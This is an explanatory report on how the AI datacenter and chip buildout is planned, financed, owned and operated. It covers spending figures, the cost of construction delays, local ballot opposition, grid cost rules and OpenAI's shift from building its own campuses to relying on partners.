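# Who should plan, finance and run the multi-trillion-dollar buildout of AI chips and datacenters

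## What does directing an AI buildout involve, and who could do it?

The AI buildout is the construction of datacenters, specialised chips and power supplies for training AI models and running them for customers. The industry calls the resulting computing capacity compute. A few American technology companies pay for most of the buildout, but investment funds, banks, chipmakers and governments have also put in money, and the company that uses a datacenter often doesn't own it. Nobody plans the whole buildout; each company, fund or ministry plans its own sites. The totals reported in the press add up these separate decisions, which the parties can still change to some extent. Directing a buildout therefore means deciding, for one campus or a programme of them, how much to build, where, with whose money and for whose use.

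### The size of the spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, expect to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 on capital expenditure, meaning long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) took this figure from the companies' earnings releases and calls. *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (The Irish Times, 2026), a column about an updated version of Columbia Business School economist Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), includes the software and cloud company Oracle instead of SpaceX and gives a total of $801 billion, up from $416 billion in 2025 and $97 billion in 2020. The five companies in this second count are usually called hyperscalers, meaning very large cloud and internet companies that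 run datacenters all over the world.

Both totals cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, so they overstate what goes to AI. They also leave out much of what outside developers build and lease to these companies. The outside money has become more important because the hyperscalers' operations no longer generate enough cash to cover their capital expenditure. That expenditure took 38 percent of their operating cash in 2020. By their own forecasts, it will take 113 percent in 2026, exceeding operating cash by $93 billion.

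Companies have promised to spend even larger sums later. By late October 2026 the same five hyperscalers had committed more than $3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg tally summarised in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026). About $1.3 trillion of it is rent on leases that have yet to begin, some of which run for 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is other orders, mainly for equipment, buildings and energy. The total is loose because each company reports its commitments differently and some of the money, such as Amazon's content deals, has nothing to do with datacenters. Not all of it is certain to be spent, either. Morgan Stanley made a similar count in August for seven companies, adding the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the parties could renegotiate many of these contracts, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Suppliers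 and developers nonetheless borrow against the contracts now, so a hyperscaler's promise can become another company's debt years before the hyperscaler pays anything.

Forecasts for the industry run from $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years. *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), an analysis from the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, takes that range from market commentary and then builds its own baseline. It starts from Wall Street's forecasts of Nvidia's sales, assumes that Nvidia accounts for 75 percent of spending on compute, and works out the buildings and power that so many chips would need. This gives about $7.6 trillion for 2026 through 2031, with annual spending rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031. The calculation includes customer demand only through Wall Street's assumptions about it, and the paper presents the result as a scenario to be varied,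 not a prediction. *Financing the Data Center Boom*, a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, cites McKinsey's estimate of nearly $7 trillion for datacenters by 2030 and Morgan Stanley's estimate of $2.9 trillion through 2028 for hardware, real estate and power.

Such estimates are uncertain and can change within months. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh put American spending at roughly 2.8 percent of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, a larger share than railroads took in the late nineteenth century. By November, the estimate had risen to 3.6 percent. The March figure relied on announced plans that could add as much as 200 gigawatts (GW) of American datacenter capacity by 2032. The industry measures datacenters by the power they draw, and a gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). At the time of the March estimate, the country had about 50 GW installed and another 36 GW under construction,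 and developers never build many of the sites they announce.

### What a campus is made of

A large AI site, usually called a campus, has five physical layers: land, power, the building with its cooling, the chips, and the network that connects the chips. Van Nieuwerburgh priced a 200 MW campus for training AI models at $8.2 billion. A campus that size would draw as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, almost around the clock. Two-thirds of the total, about $5.6 billion, is for computing equipment, mostly servers full of AI chips, plus the network and storage. The building costs about $2.2 billion, and substations, grid connection and other power works add about $0.4 billion.

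Land adds little to the total cost, and developers choose it mainly for the electricity they can get there. Training a model is a long batch job that can run far from any city, but answering users' requests often works better close to them. Cooling has changed more than anything else about the building. A rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, and fans could remove the heat. A rack of current AI chips draws 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, so operators have to pipe liquid to the chips.

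These layers wear out at different speeds. Lee and Greenbaum give AI chips a useful life of four to six years, buildings about 20, and power infrastructure often 25 or more. Land does not wear out. Spreading the cost of the 200 MW campus evenly over those lifetimes, with five years for all the computing equipment, gives annual costs of $1.1 billion for the equipment, $110 million for the building and $16 million for the power works. The equipment, which the owner must replace soonest, therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the annual cost of owning the campus. An owner who keeps the site for 20 years will equip it four times and, at constant prices, spend ten times as much on equipment as on the building.

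The 20-year figure is an accounting convention and may be optimistic. Lee and Greenbaum report that developers now find datacenters designed less than two years ago short of the power and cooling that the next chips need. The chips could also last longer than critics expect. Rents for older Nvidia models have stayed high enough to suggest lives of five or six years, though a general shortage of compute may be keeping those rents high. In any case, signing for a grid connection is a bet on the 2040s and buying chips is a bet on the next five years, and it is not obvious that the same party should make both.

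### Six roles

An AI buildout involves six distinct roles, often filled by different parties. The planner decides how much to build, where and when, and which chips to order. The financier provides the money, as a shareholder or lender. The owner holds legal title to the assets. The operator keeps the machines running and decides which jobs run on them. The user trains or runs models on them. The bearer of residual risk takes any loss that remains after every contract and guarantee has paid out.

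Cloud companies used to fill nearly all of these roles themselves. They now use a mix of owned sites, leased sites and partnerships, which Van Nieuwerburgh says has separated those who use compute from those who own the assets and those who ultimately bear the financial risk. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, says that in the usual arrangement a hyperscaler and its partners, often private lenders, set up a dedicated company to buy or develop the datacenter. This company may be a joint venture, owned by several firms, or a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity set up to hold the asset and borrow against it.

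Meta's Hyperion campus, one of the largest single projects so far at about 2 GW, is a good example. Meta planned it and at first owned it outright, then sold 80 percent to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The joint venture that now owns the site borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025, toward a total investment of about $30 billion. Meta will be the only tenant, on five successive four-year leases from 2029 to 2049. It may leave at any renewal. If it does, the owners will offer the site for sale, and Meta must make up the difference if the price falls below a guaranteed minimum.

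So Meta is planner and user, bond investors are the main financiers, and Blue Owl is the majority owner. It is less clear who bears the residual risk. Meta's guarantee protects the bondholders against a fall in the site's value, but, as Van Nieuwerburgh points out, a guarantee depends on the guarantor's ability to pay. If Meta could not pay, the bondholders would bear the loss. Shareholders in the joint venture could lose their stake well before that. By the benchmarks for the 200 MW campus, $30 billion is about the price of the buildings and power for 2 GW, so Meta would still have to buy the chips, for perhaps another $56 billion. Meta would then own the short-lived assets, and others would own most of the long-lived ones.

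The split raises the cost of borrowing. The bonds pay 6.58 percent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly, which adds over $5 billion in interest over their life. In return, Meta keeps the debt out of its reported accounts. AI developers, the companies that train leading models, have a more pressing reason to divide the roles. When Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating and could not have supported financing on this scale alone, so they rented capacity from hyperscalers and in effect relied on the hyperscalers' credit.

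### Five arrangements

The argument over who should hold these roles became public in February 2024, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about expanding the world's capacity to make chips. The plan could reportedly require up to $7 trillion. By that account, OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies would together pay for new chip factories, existing chipmakers would run them, and OpenAI would promise to be a large customer. Many people thought the figure absurd at the time. It is close to Lee and Greenbaum's current baseline projection for the entire industry's spending on chips, datacenters and power through 2031, though Altman's plan, as reported, concerned the supply of chips.

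The next proposal was smaller and concerned datacenters. On 21 January 2025 President Donald Trump announced Stargate, a joint venture that was to invest $100 billion at first and a further $400 billion over four years. The Japanese investor SoftBank was responsible for its finances and OpenAI for its operations (Nolan, *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?*, 2025). As before, an AI developer proposed to direct a very large programme mostly with other people's money, but this time it had a president's endorsement. Meanwhile, hyperscalers were building datacenters of their own, and governments in Europe and elsewhere were drawing up public programmes.

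Five arrangements cover most of what companies and governments have tried or proposed. The table shows each in its pure form.

| Arrangement | Planner | Financier | Owner | Operator | User | Bearer of residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI developer | The developer | Its shareholders and lenders | The developer | The developer | The developer | Its shareholders, then its lenders |
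| Established cloud company | The cloud company | Its own cash flow and bonds | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company and its customers, AI developers among them | Its shareholders |
| Group of firms | The partners, by contract | Partners, funds and banks | A joint venture or special-purpose vehicle | A cloud company or specialist firm | Usually one AI developer or cloud company | Whichever partners or lenders the contracts leave exposed |
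| One government | A ministry or agency | The treasury, sometimes with private investors | The state or a state-backed company | A public laboratory or contractor | Researchers, agencies, domestic firms | Taxpayers |
| Several governments | A joint body | Several treasuries, sometimes with private investors | A shared entity | A contractor or member state | Users in the member states | Taxpayers of the members, in agreed shares |

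Real projects can combine rows, as Hyperion does with a cloud company as planner and a group of firms as owner. The last row also has a looser variant. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes that democracies speed up approvals for one another's investments, secure supplies of critical minerals together and share safety research. Private companies would still plan and own the datacenters, and the paper advises governments against spending scarce public money on a lucrative industry. This kind of allied buildout would change the conditions under which firms build, but most of the six roles would stay with the same parties.

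### Three tests

An arrangement for directing the buildout must first deliver working datacenters, which takes chips, permits and above all electricity, as well as money. The measure that captures most of this is time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a hypothetical 100 MW datacenter in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of the datacenter's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost about $441 million. They concede that the model needs many contestable assumptions, so the exact sums deserve little weight. The more useful finding is that a year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price. An arrangement does well on this test if its chips run when its planners promised, and the sum it announced matters very little.

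Directing the buildout also involves deciding who bears the losses, which may be large. The research firm Gartner estimates that datacenters need to earn a cumulative $8.5 trillion through 2030 and will get back no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*). Lee and Greenbaum think such a gap could close, because cheaper compute has tended to create uses that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Nobody can settle that dispute in advance, but we can trace who would pay if Gartner is right, from the tenant to the guarantor, the lenders and, in some cases, the taxpayer. Spreading the loss over more parties does not make it smaller, but it matters whether those parties chose the risk and were paid for it. Hyperion's bondholders chose theirs and earn 6.58 percent for it, more than taxpayers get for backing a public project.

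Concentration of power is the hardest of the three to measure, and legal ownership is a poor guide to it. A pension fund that holds a datacenter's bonds has no say over which models are trained there, while a sole tenant that owns no part of the building may have almost complete control over that choice. Power depends on who can grant or refuse access to compute, and on how much compute that decision covers. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The same share would mean something different in the hands of a government, which also has an army and a police force.

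An arrangement that does well on one test can do badly on another. A single company that fills all six roles can decide quickly and loses its own money if it is wrong, but it also controls everything it builds. Dividing the roles brings in more capital and spreads the losses, but it slows decisions because each added party has to agree. It also doesn't necessarily spread control. Meta, for example, sold four-fifths of Hyperion and remains the only company that will use it.

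## What does it take to get a large AI campus running on time?

Whoever directs a campus has to secure land and power, order equipment years ahead, manage construction, time the chip deliveries, run the finished site and keep the consent of the people who live near it. The planner can hire other firms for most of this but remains responsible for the sequence, because the campus earns nothing until the building, electricity and chips are all in place.

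### From a site to running chips

Land accounts for only about 1 percent of a campus's capital expenditure, and permits alone rarely determine the schedule. An industry operator told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that developers usually seek permits at several sites at once, and that specialist firms often finish the permitting and then sell the site to a hyperscaler. The operator thought securing energy caused more delay than permitting.

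A campus that wants power from the grid joins a queue while the utility works out whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. Reported waits for new datacenters average one to three years across the United States, but they run to seven years in northern Virginia, five to seven in Britain and as many as ten in the Netherlands. Speculative applications make the queues longer. Industry insiders say that two-thirds of datacenter requests for power disappear once developers have to pay to keep their place. A campus is easier to connect if it promises to draw less power at peak times. The International Energy Agency estimates that American and EU grids could take about 110 GW of new datacenters if these cut their demand 1 percent of the time.

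Many builders avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines or engines, which can save a year or more. xAI used roughly 460 MW of turbines at its first Colossus datacenter in Tennessee, and started running turbines before regulators had issued formal air permits. On-site power costs more than grid power in most markets, and it needs spare machines or batteries to be reliable. Turbines are also scarce. Buyers of the larger models wait two to three years or more, and the manufacturer GE Vernova says it has sold out through 2028. Few contractors have run on-site plants at gigawatt scale, so most operators treat gas as a temporary source until the grid connection is ready.

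Grid connections and on-site power plants both need heavy electrical equipment, which planners have to order early. Large transformers, which change the voltage of the current, are built to order. They now take more than two years on average to reach North American buyers, and sometimes five, up from one year before the pandemic. Nvidia announced in 2024 that it would release new chips every year instead of every two years. Planners therefore often commit to a site's electrical design before they know which chips it will hold.

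Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, which limits how much money a late building ties up. That may change, because Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect operators to sign longer contracts with chip designers or make their own chips, and either could fix delivery dates in advance. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh gave for a 200 MW campus, the computing equipment for 100 MW costs about $2.8 billion. Over a five-year life, it loses about $560 million in value a year, even in a warehouse.

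### What a year of delay costs

The Carnegie estimate of about $550 million for a year's delay comes from a model in which a hyperscaler builds on open land, pays from its own cash flow and fills the datacenter with Nvidia's GB200 chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues include the costs of equipment, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes, and the number of months until the first chips run. They assume that each GB200 rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70 percent of the time, that rents fall as newer chips come out, and that the owner replaces the chips every four years. The estimate is the average of two runs of the model, one for a site that waits for the grid and one for a site that starts on gas.

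The model counts cash flows over 12 years and adds a final value for the business, equal to eight times its average annual earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation. It discounts both at about 6 percent a year after inflation. For the United States, this gives a life-cycle value of roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose under various changes.

| Change | Loss of life-cycle value ($ million) |
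|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State tax breaks end | 338 |
| Electricity price rises by half | 221 |
| Three-month delay | 178 |
| 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | 172 |
| Price of on-site turbines doubles | 168 |
| Immediate federal tax write-off for equipment ends | 61 |
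| 5 percent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | 43 |

The order of the rows depends partly on which changes Phillips-Robins and colleagues chose to compare. For example, losing the state tax breaks costs nearly twice as much as a three-month delay. But a year's delay is common in this industry, unlike a doubling of the electricity price. Electricity costs less than 5 percent of annual revenue under the model's main assumptions, so it matters less than many people expect. A six-month delay costs well over half as much as a year's delay because the model counts cash in whole years, so a short delay can move a large chip purchase into the next year.

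The estimated cost of a one-year delay is close to the effect of discounting alone. At 6 percent, money that arrives a year late is worth about 5.7 percent less, which is $570 million on $10 billion. The estimate is in effect for an owner who gets the same datacenter a year later and also buys the chips a year later. If the chips had already arrived, the loss would be roughly twice as large, because the owner would also lose a year of their useful life. The estimate also excludes what an AI developer might lose to a competitor that trained a better model in the meantime.

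Demand matters more than anything in the table. If an operator kept the chips busy 73.5 percent of the time instead of 70, revenue would be 5 percent higher and life-cycle value would rise by about 8.5 percent, which is more than a one-year delay takes away. So the conclusion by Phillips-Robins and colleagues that time to power matters most holds for the things that a government or a choice of site can change. A builder that opened early but could not fill its machines would do worse than a late builder with steady customers.

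A campus of 1 GW is ten times as large. Multiplying by ten gives a life-cycle value of about $100 billion and a loss of $5.5 billion for each year of delay, or around $460 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the economics are similar at that size, because the cost of servers, networks and most construction grows in step with computing capacity. The result is still rough, for several reasons:

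- Large campuses open in phases. If one of four 250 MW phases is a year late, the loss is nearer $1.4 billion than $5.5 billion.
- The $10 rent is close to what a customer pays for an hour on demand. A tenant that takes a whole gigawatt for years will usually pay less, which makes every month of delay cheaper.
- The 6 percent rate describes big technology companies. For a builder whose money costs 10 percent, a year's wait removes about 9 percent of the value.
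- Substations and grid connections come in large steps, and on-site gas is harder to use at this scale, so a gigawatt campus is also more likely to be late.

### How long it takes in different countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the first chips start running about 22 months after project approval in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the ten countries they studied take between two and three years. By their figures, building in Germany instead of the United States adds almost 18 months, which would reduce the value of an American-style project by nearly 9 percent.

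These estimates involved a lot of judgment. For the American one, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with data from the research group Epoch AI on 23 large projects, 20 of which had usable start dates. Sites with their own power took an average of 13 months to reach their first phase, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these to 18 and 30 months, because the queues have grown and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects, and then took the midpoint. They have moderate to high confidence in the American estimate and moderate to low confidence in those for other countries. The UAE estimate is based largely on a single project still under construction.

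The figures also exclude the early search for a site, its first permits, and the further year or so that a 100 MW datacenter takes to reach full capacity. They describe places that welcome datacenters, such as Texas, rather than the average American state. Individual projects vary far more than national medians do. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW running in 13 months, while the operator Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100 MW site.

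Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to put AI projects first, whereas an American campus has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. Even so, private builders in permissive American states are only two months slower than the UAE. Texas regulators approved the gas turbines for Abilene in 11 days. In Indiana, a datacenter that Amazon built for Anthropic went through construction and air-quality permitting at the same time and had nearly 500 MW running within 18 months. Public money alone has not brought the same speed. The EU's planned AI gigafactories had not broken ground more than a year after Brussels announced them. If the war with Iran delayed Emirati projects by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall from first to sixth in the model's ranking.

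### The record of megaprojects

Most large projects finish late or over budget. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, draws on Flyvbjerg's decades of data on more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries. Only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5 percent also delivered the benefits their sponsors had promised.

Average cost overruns vary widely by type of project. After inflation, nuclear power stations cost an average of 120 percent more than planned, IT projects 73 percent and buildings 62 percent. The average overrun was 16 percent for fossil fuel plants, 13 percent for wind farms, 8 percent for transmission lines and 1 percent for solar farms. About 18 percent of IT projects overran by at least 50 percent, and those projects cost an average of 447 percent more than planned. Flyvbjerg compares the final cost with the estimate at the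 final decision to build. Some construction researchers, including Peter Love, argue that such baselines overstate the problem because a project's scope often changes before the builder signs its main contracts.

Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute the gap between solar and nuclear power to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, and the crew gets faster as it installs them. A nuclear station is closer to a one-off and can't be used half-built. Their list doesn't include datacenters, which share features with both. A large campus repeats the same hall and fills each one with standard racks, and the first hall can earn money while crews build the next. The quick results in Texas and Indiana fit that pattern.

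Builders can copy a hall design from one campus to the next, but new chips soon outgrow it. The power supply is also hard to standardise at gigawatt scale, because builders have to negotiate each grid connection separately. At the Ports Pike project in Ohio, which OpenAI will use, development beyond the first stage will require new power plants, including gas plants, and new transmission lines.

Overspending is also less dangerous for a datacenter than for a dam, because two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment bought from a supplier. On the 200 MW campus that Van Nieuwerburgh priced, a typical 62 percent overrun on the building would add about $1.4 billion, or 17 percent of the total. A year's delay at that size would cost around $1.1 billion by the Carnegie model's figures. So a builder with an ordinary record on buildings could lose as much to overspending as to a delay of a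 year or more, and could easily suffer both.

### Local consent

From the start of 2026 to 13 November, American voters decided 47 local ballot measures on datacenters, and 46 of the results limited development, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*. Of the 41 measures decided on 3 November, 40 went against datacenters.

These votes took place mostly where opponents had already organised. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) cites a September count in which residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the average town would vote. But opposition is also broad. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 72 percent of voters said they would oppose a new datacenter in their community (The Straits Times, *US midterms*).

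Of the 40 results, 25 created rules with legal force, according to the breakdown in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Nine were advisory votes, and in the other six, voters rejected measures that would have helped particular sites, including four rezonings in Wilmington, Ohio. The 25 binding measures were five complete bans, 12 partial bans, three six-month pauses, two zoning measures, two requirements that large projects go to a public vote, and one rule in Perry, Ohio, that developers who want certain tax breaks must give the community financial guarantees.

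Many of the restrictions apply only to sites that draw more than 25 MW, so they allow an ordinary datacenter but block every campus discussed here, including the 100 MW example. They mostly affect future sites, though, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes early signs that approved sites with power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to open. This helps companies that secured their land early, whichever arrangement they belong to, and hurts newcomers, including governments that have yet to choose a site.

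Harwood, North Dakota, the one town that voted the other way, already had a campus under construction. Residents rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 votes to 105, but the new rules would not have applied to the existing project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The mayor and the local chamber of commerce had campaigned against the proposal. A councillor feared that the developer, Applied Digital, would try to remove its site from the town, along with its tax payments. Construction had begun less than a month after residents first heard of the project.

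A company that loses a vote in one town can usually look for another, so a statewide ban would matter much more. So far such bans have failed. A proposed Ohio constitutional amendment to ban datacenters above 25 MW fell short of the 413,487 signatures it needed, and its supporters are aiming for November 2027. Maine's legislature voted to stop permits for datacenters of 20 MW or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. At least 21 Maine municipalities had already adopted similar restrictions, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026).

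The largest risk to builders may be in Texas, where governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium on datacenter projects until the state has more thorough rules. The moratorium is not law, but the Carnegie estimate of 24 months assumes a state as welcoming as Texas has been. An extra year on American projects would drop the United States from second to fifth in the model's ranking.

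Opposition was slowing projects well before the election. Local opponents disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch (cited in Bass, 2026, *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash*). The count includes projects that were only delayed, so the $68 billion is the total value of the affected projects, not the amount lost. Opponents can also target the financing. Residents of Clarksville, Arkansas, forced referendums, scheduled for 1 December, on ordinances that allow up to $55 billion in industrial development bonds for two related datacenter projects.

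### Who pays for the grid, and which promises count

Residents often object to a new campus because they expect to pay for its electricity. A utility that builds lines, substations or power plants for a campus recovers the cost through rates that a state commission approves. If the campus opens late, or uses less power than its owner forecast, other customers may cover the difference. None of the contracts between developers, lenders and tenants covers this loss.

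In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio ordered the utility AEP Ohio to charge new datacenters above 25 MW for at least 85 percent of the electricity they say they need, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. Developers must also show that they can afford this, and pay a fee if they cancel. Such a rule protects households and discourages speculative applications for grid connections, so it can also shorten the queue for serious builders.

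Most companies' promises to pay for the power infrastructure their datacenters need are voluntary. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities and regulators for rates that cover the full cost of the power plants and grid upgrades its AI datacenters need, according to TheEnergyMag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026), but only regulators can put such rates into force. OpenAI made a similar promise that month, and Anthropic followed in February. In Wisconsin, OpenAI and its partners said they would underwrite all of the power infrastructure their campus needs, Bisnow reported. OpenAI and other large technology companies later signed a White House pledge on the costs of new datacenters, which also has no legal force, according to Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as 'compute campuses,' unveils new framework*.

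OpenAI went further on 5 November, two days after the elections, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, a plan it said it had been working on for months. It promised to pay the full cost of its campuses' electricity and supporting infrastructure, and to provide financial assurances before major spending begins, so that other customers do not pay if OpenAI delays or cancels a project. It also promised to cut its power use when the grid is under strain and to publish each site's water and electricity use, construction plans and independent noise studies.

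OpenAI also gave up non-disclosure agreements with public officials, except to protect security information, trade secrets and similar material. These agreements had kept residents from learning about projects until it was too late to object. For each campus, the company will publish a local version of its terms and report on progress every year, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*.

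These promises cost a builder less than delay does. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the power infrastructure for 100 MW costs about $200 million, while a six-month delay costs $353 million in the Carnegie model. A company that pays for all the upgrades to get connected six months sooner comes out ahead, unless it also has to pay for a new power plant.

The promises constrain the builder much less than the ballot results do. A town can enforce a ban it has passed, but it usually cannot enforce a pledge unless the company has put the same terms into a permit, a development agreement or a contract with the utility. OpenAI itself calls voluntary commitments a starting point and has asked lawmakers to make several of them compulsory, including limits on non-disclosure agreements and a duty to cover electricity costs.

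OpenAI's pledge covers future campuses that it owns and operates, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres*. At Ports Pike, SB Energy will build, own and operate the datacenter. OpenAI will lease it for 20 years and start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. As worded, the pledge does not cover this campus, so residents there would need the same commitments from SB Energy, the utility or the state.

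## Can one AI developer direct its own buildout?

A developer in full control of its buildout would plan, own and run the campuses where it trains its models. At the end of 2026, only SpaceX comes close, through the AI division that used to be xAI. OpenAI set out to build for itself but changed course after lenders reportedly doubted it could repay them. Anthropic has signed about $900 billion of compute contracts but still owns very little.

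### Why a developer would want its own campus

A developer that designs its own site can fit the racks, network and cooling to the models it plans to train, while a cloud company has to design for many customers. But a developer can control the design without owning the site. ZDNet Korea, summarising a report by The Information, says that since March 2026 OpenAI has kept design in-house and left construction to others. An industry insider quoted in the article thinks this preserves OpenAI's bargaining power, presumably because a customer with its own design can take it to another builder.

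Independence from rivals is a better reason for a developer to own datacenters. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with compute while developing competing models, and they are also its investors, customers and distributors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that their incentives may not match its own, and that it would suffer if a supplier cut off its compute or raised the price, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Owning datacenters would solve only part of this problem, because a developer would still need someone to sell its models. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 came through the same three companies' cloud businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*.

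Developers also know things about future demand that a cloud company can only guess from orders. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that in the first half of 2026, serving customers took at most 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill, while training, research and internal use took at least 66 percent. The size and timing of that larger share depend on research plans that a developer would rather not show a competitor. But Anthropic rents nearly all of its compute and still manages it as one pool, moving work between research and customers. So a developer can coordinate its research and computing capacity without owning the machines, as long as its contracts give it enough of them.

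### Why it is hard

Most developers cannot pay for a campus themselves. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. At the prices Van Nieuwerburgh gave for a 200 MW campus, a 1 GW campus would cost about $41 billion, more than three times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

A developer's campus also starts with only one customer. If demand for the developer's models falls, a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft can move the idle chips to another client or to one of its own products, but a developer running its own campus would have to rent them out. That is easy during a shortage of compute, but the developer would most need to do it during a glut, when other owners would be looking for customers too.

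Developers can get some of the construction experience they need by hiring. In March 2025 OpenAI recruited Chris Malone, who had worked on infrastructure at Google for more than a decade and then at Meta, to run its datacenters. Sachin Katti, formerly Intel's chief technology officer, joined that November. But lenders also look at the company's own record, and the savings that Flyvbjerg and Gardner attribute to repetition go to builders that have already built the same thing many times.

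### OpenAI changes its plans

OpenAI's published plans were at their largest in late 2025. In September OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites for Stargate, its venture with SoftBank and Oracle, which brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW. Altman later put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Oracle and SoftBank were to develop the five sites with OpenAI, but OpenAI also wanted to build datacenters itself. According to ZDNet Korea, lenders questioned whether OpenAI could repay them, and the plan to build its own datacenters stalled. OpenAI then signed supply deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses and with the chipmakers AMD and Cerebras.

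In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The cut from Altman's earlier figure of $1.4 trillion was probably smaller than it looks, because that figure covered eight years and so included spending well past 2030.

The largest physical retreat came in March, when OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to expand the flagship campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, mentions trouble with financing, delays in getting power and a change in OpenAI's demand forecasts. Winter weather had also knocked out liquid cooling at the site for several days, which damaged relations with Crusoe, the site's infrastructure provider. Katti said that OpenAI had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and OpenAI reportedly preferred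 new sites that it could design around Nvidia's latest chips. These explanations could all be true, and nobody outside the companies can say which mattered most.

In the same month OpenAI split its compute organisation, which had reported to its president, Greg Brockman, into three groups. One designs datacenters, one handles deals with cloud and chip companies, and one runs the sites. Katti took charge of infrastructure. Deals replaced much of OpenAI's own building, though a company that meant to build everything itself would also need a group to handle them.

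OpenAI also paused a project in Britain that spring because of energy costs and dropped its site in Norway, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. Press reports had named Meta as a possible tenant for the abandoned expansion at Abilene, but Microsoft took over capacity there and at Narvik, the Norwegian site. The losses from these changes are hard to see because, as long as compute is scarce, another company will take over a site that a developer leaves.

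OpenAI's own account of these months is much more positive. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published on 29 April 2026, the company said that its strategy had not changed and that it had already secured more than the 10 GW it had promised for 2029. It had added over 3 GW in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. Most of this was contracted capacity, which can be years away from running. OpenAI also called its approach "partner-centric" and argued that "no single company can build the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age alone", which amounts to rejecting the single-developer model.

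OpenAI still plans to build at large scale, though. A presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal put spending on compute and infrastructure at $856 billion through 2030, up 43 percent from the February figure (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, since the February target covered only compute. The cash OpenAI expected to burn over the same period fell from about $305 billion in its May projection to $278 billion. Planned spending can rise while cash burn falls because partners pay for much of the construction up front and recover the money later from OpenAI's payments. The July plan also assumed that OpenAI's revenue would grow from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

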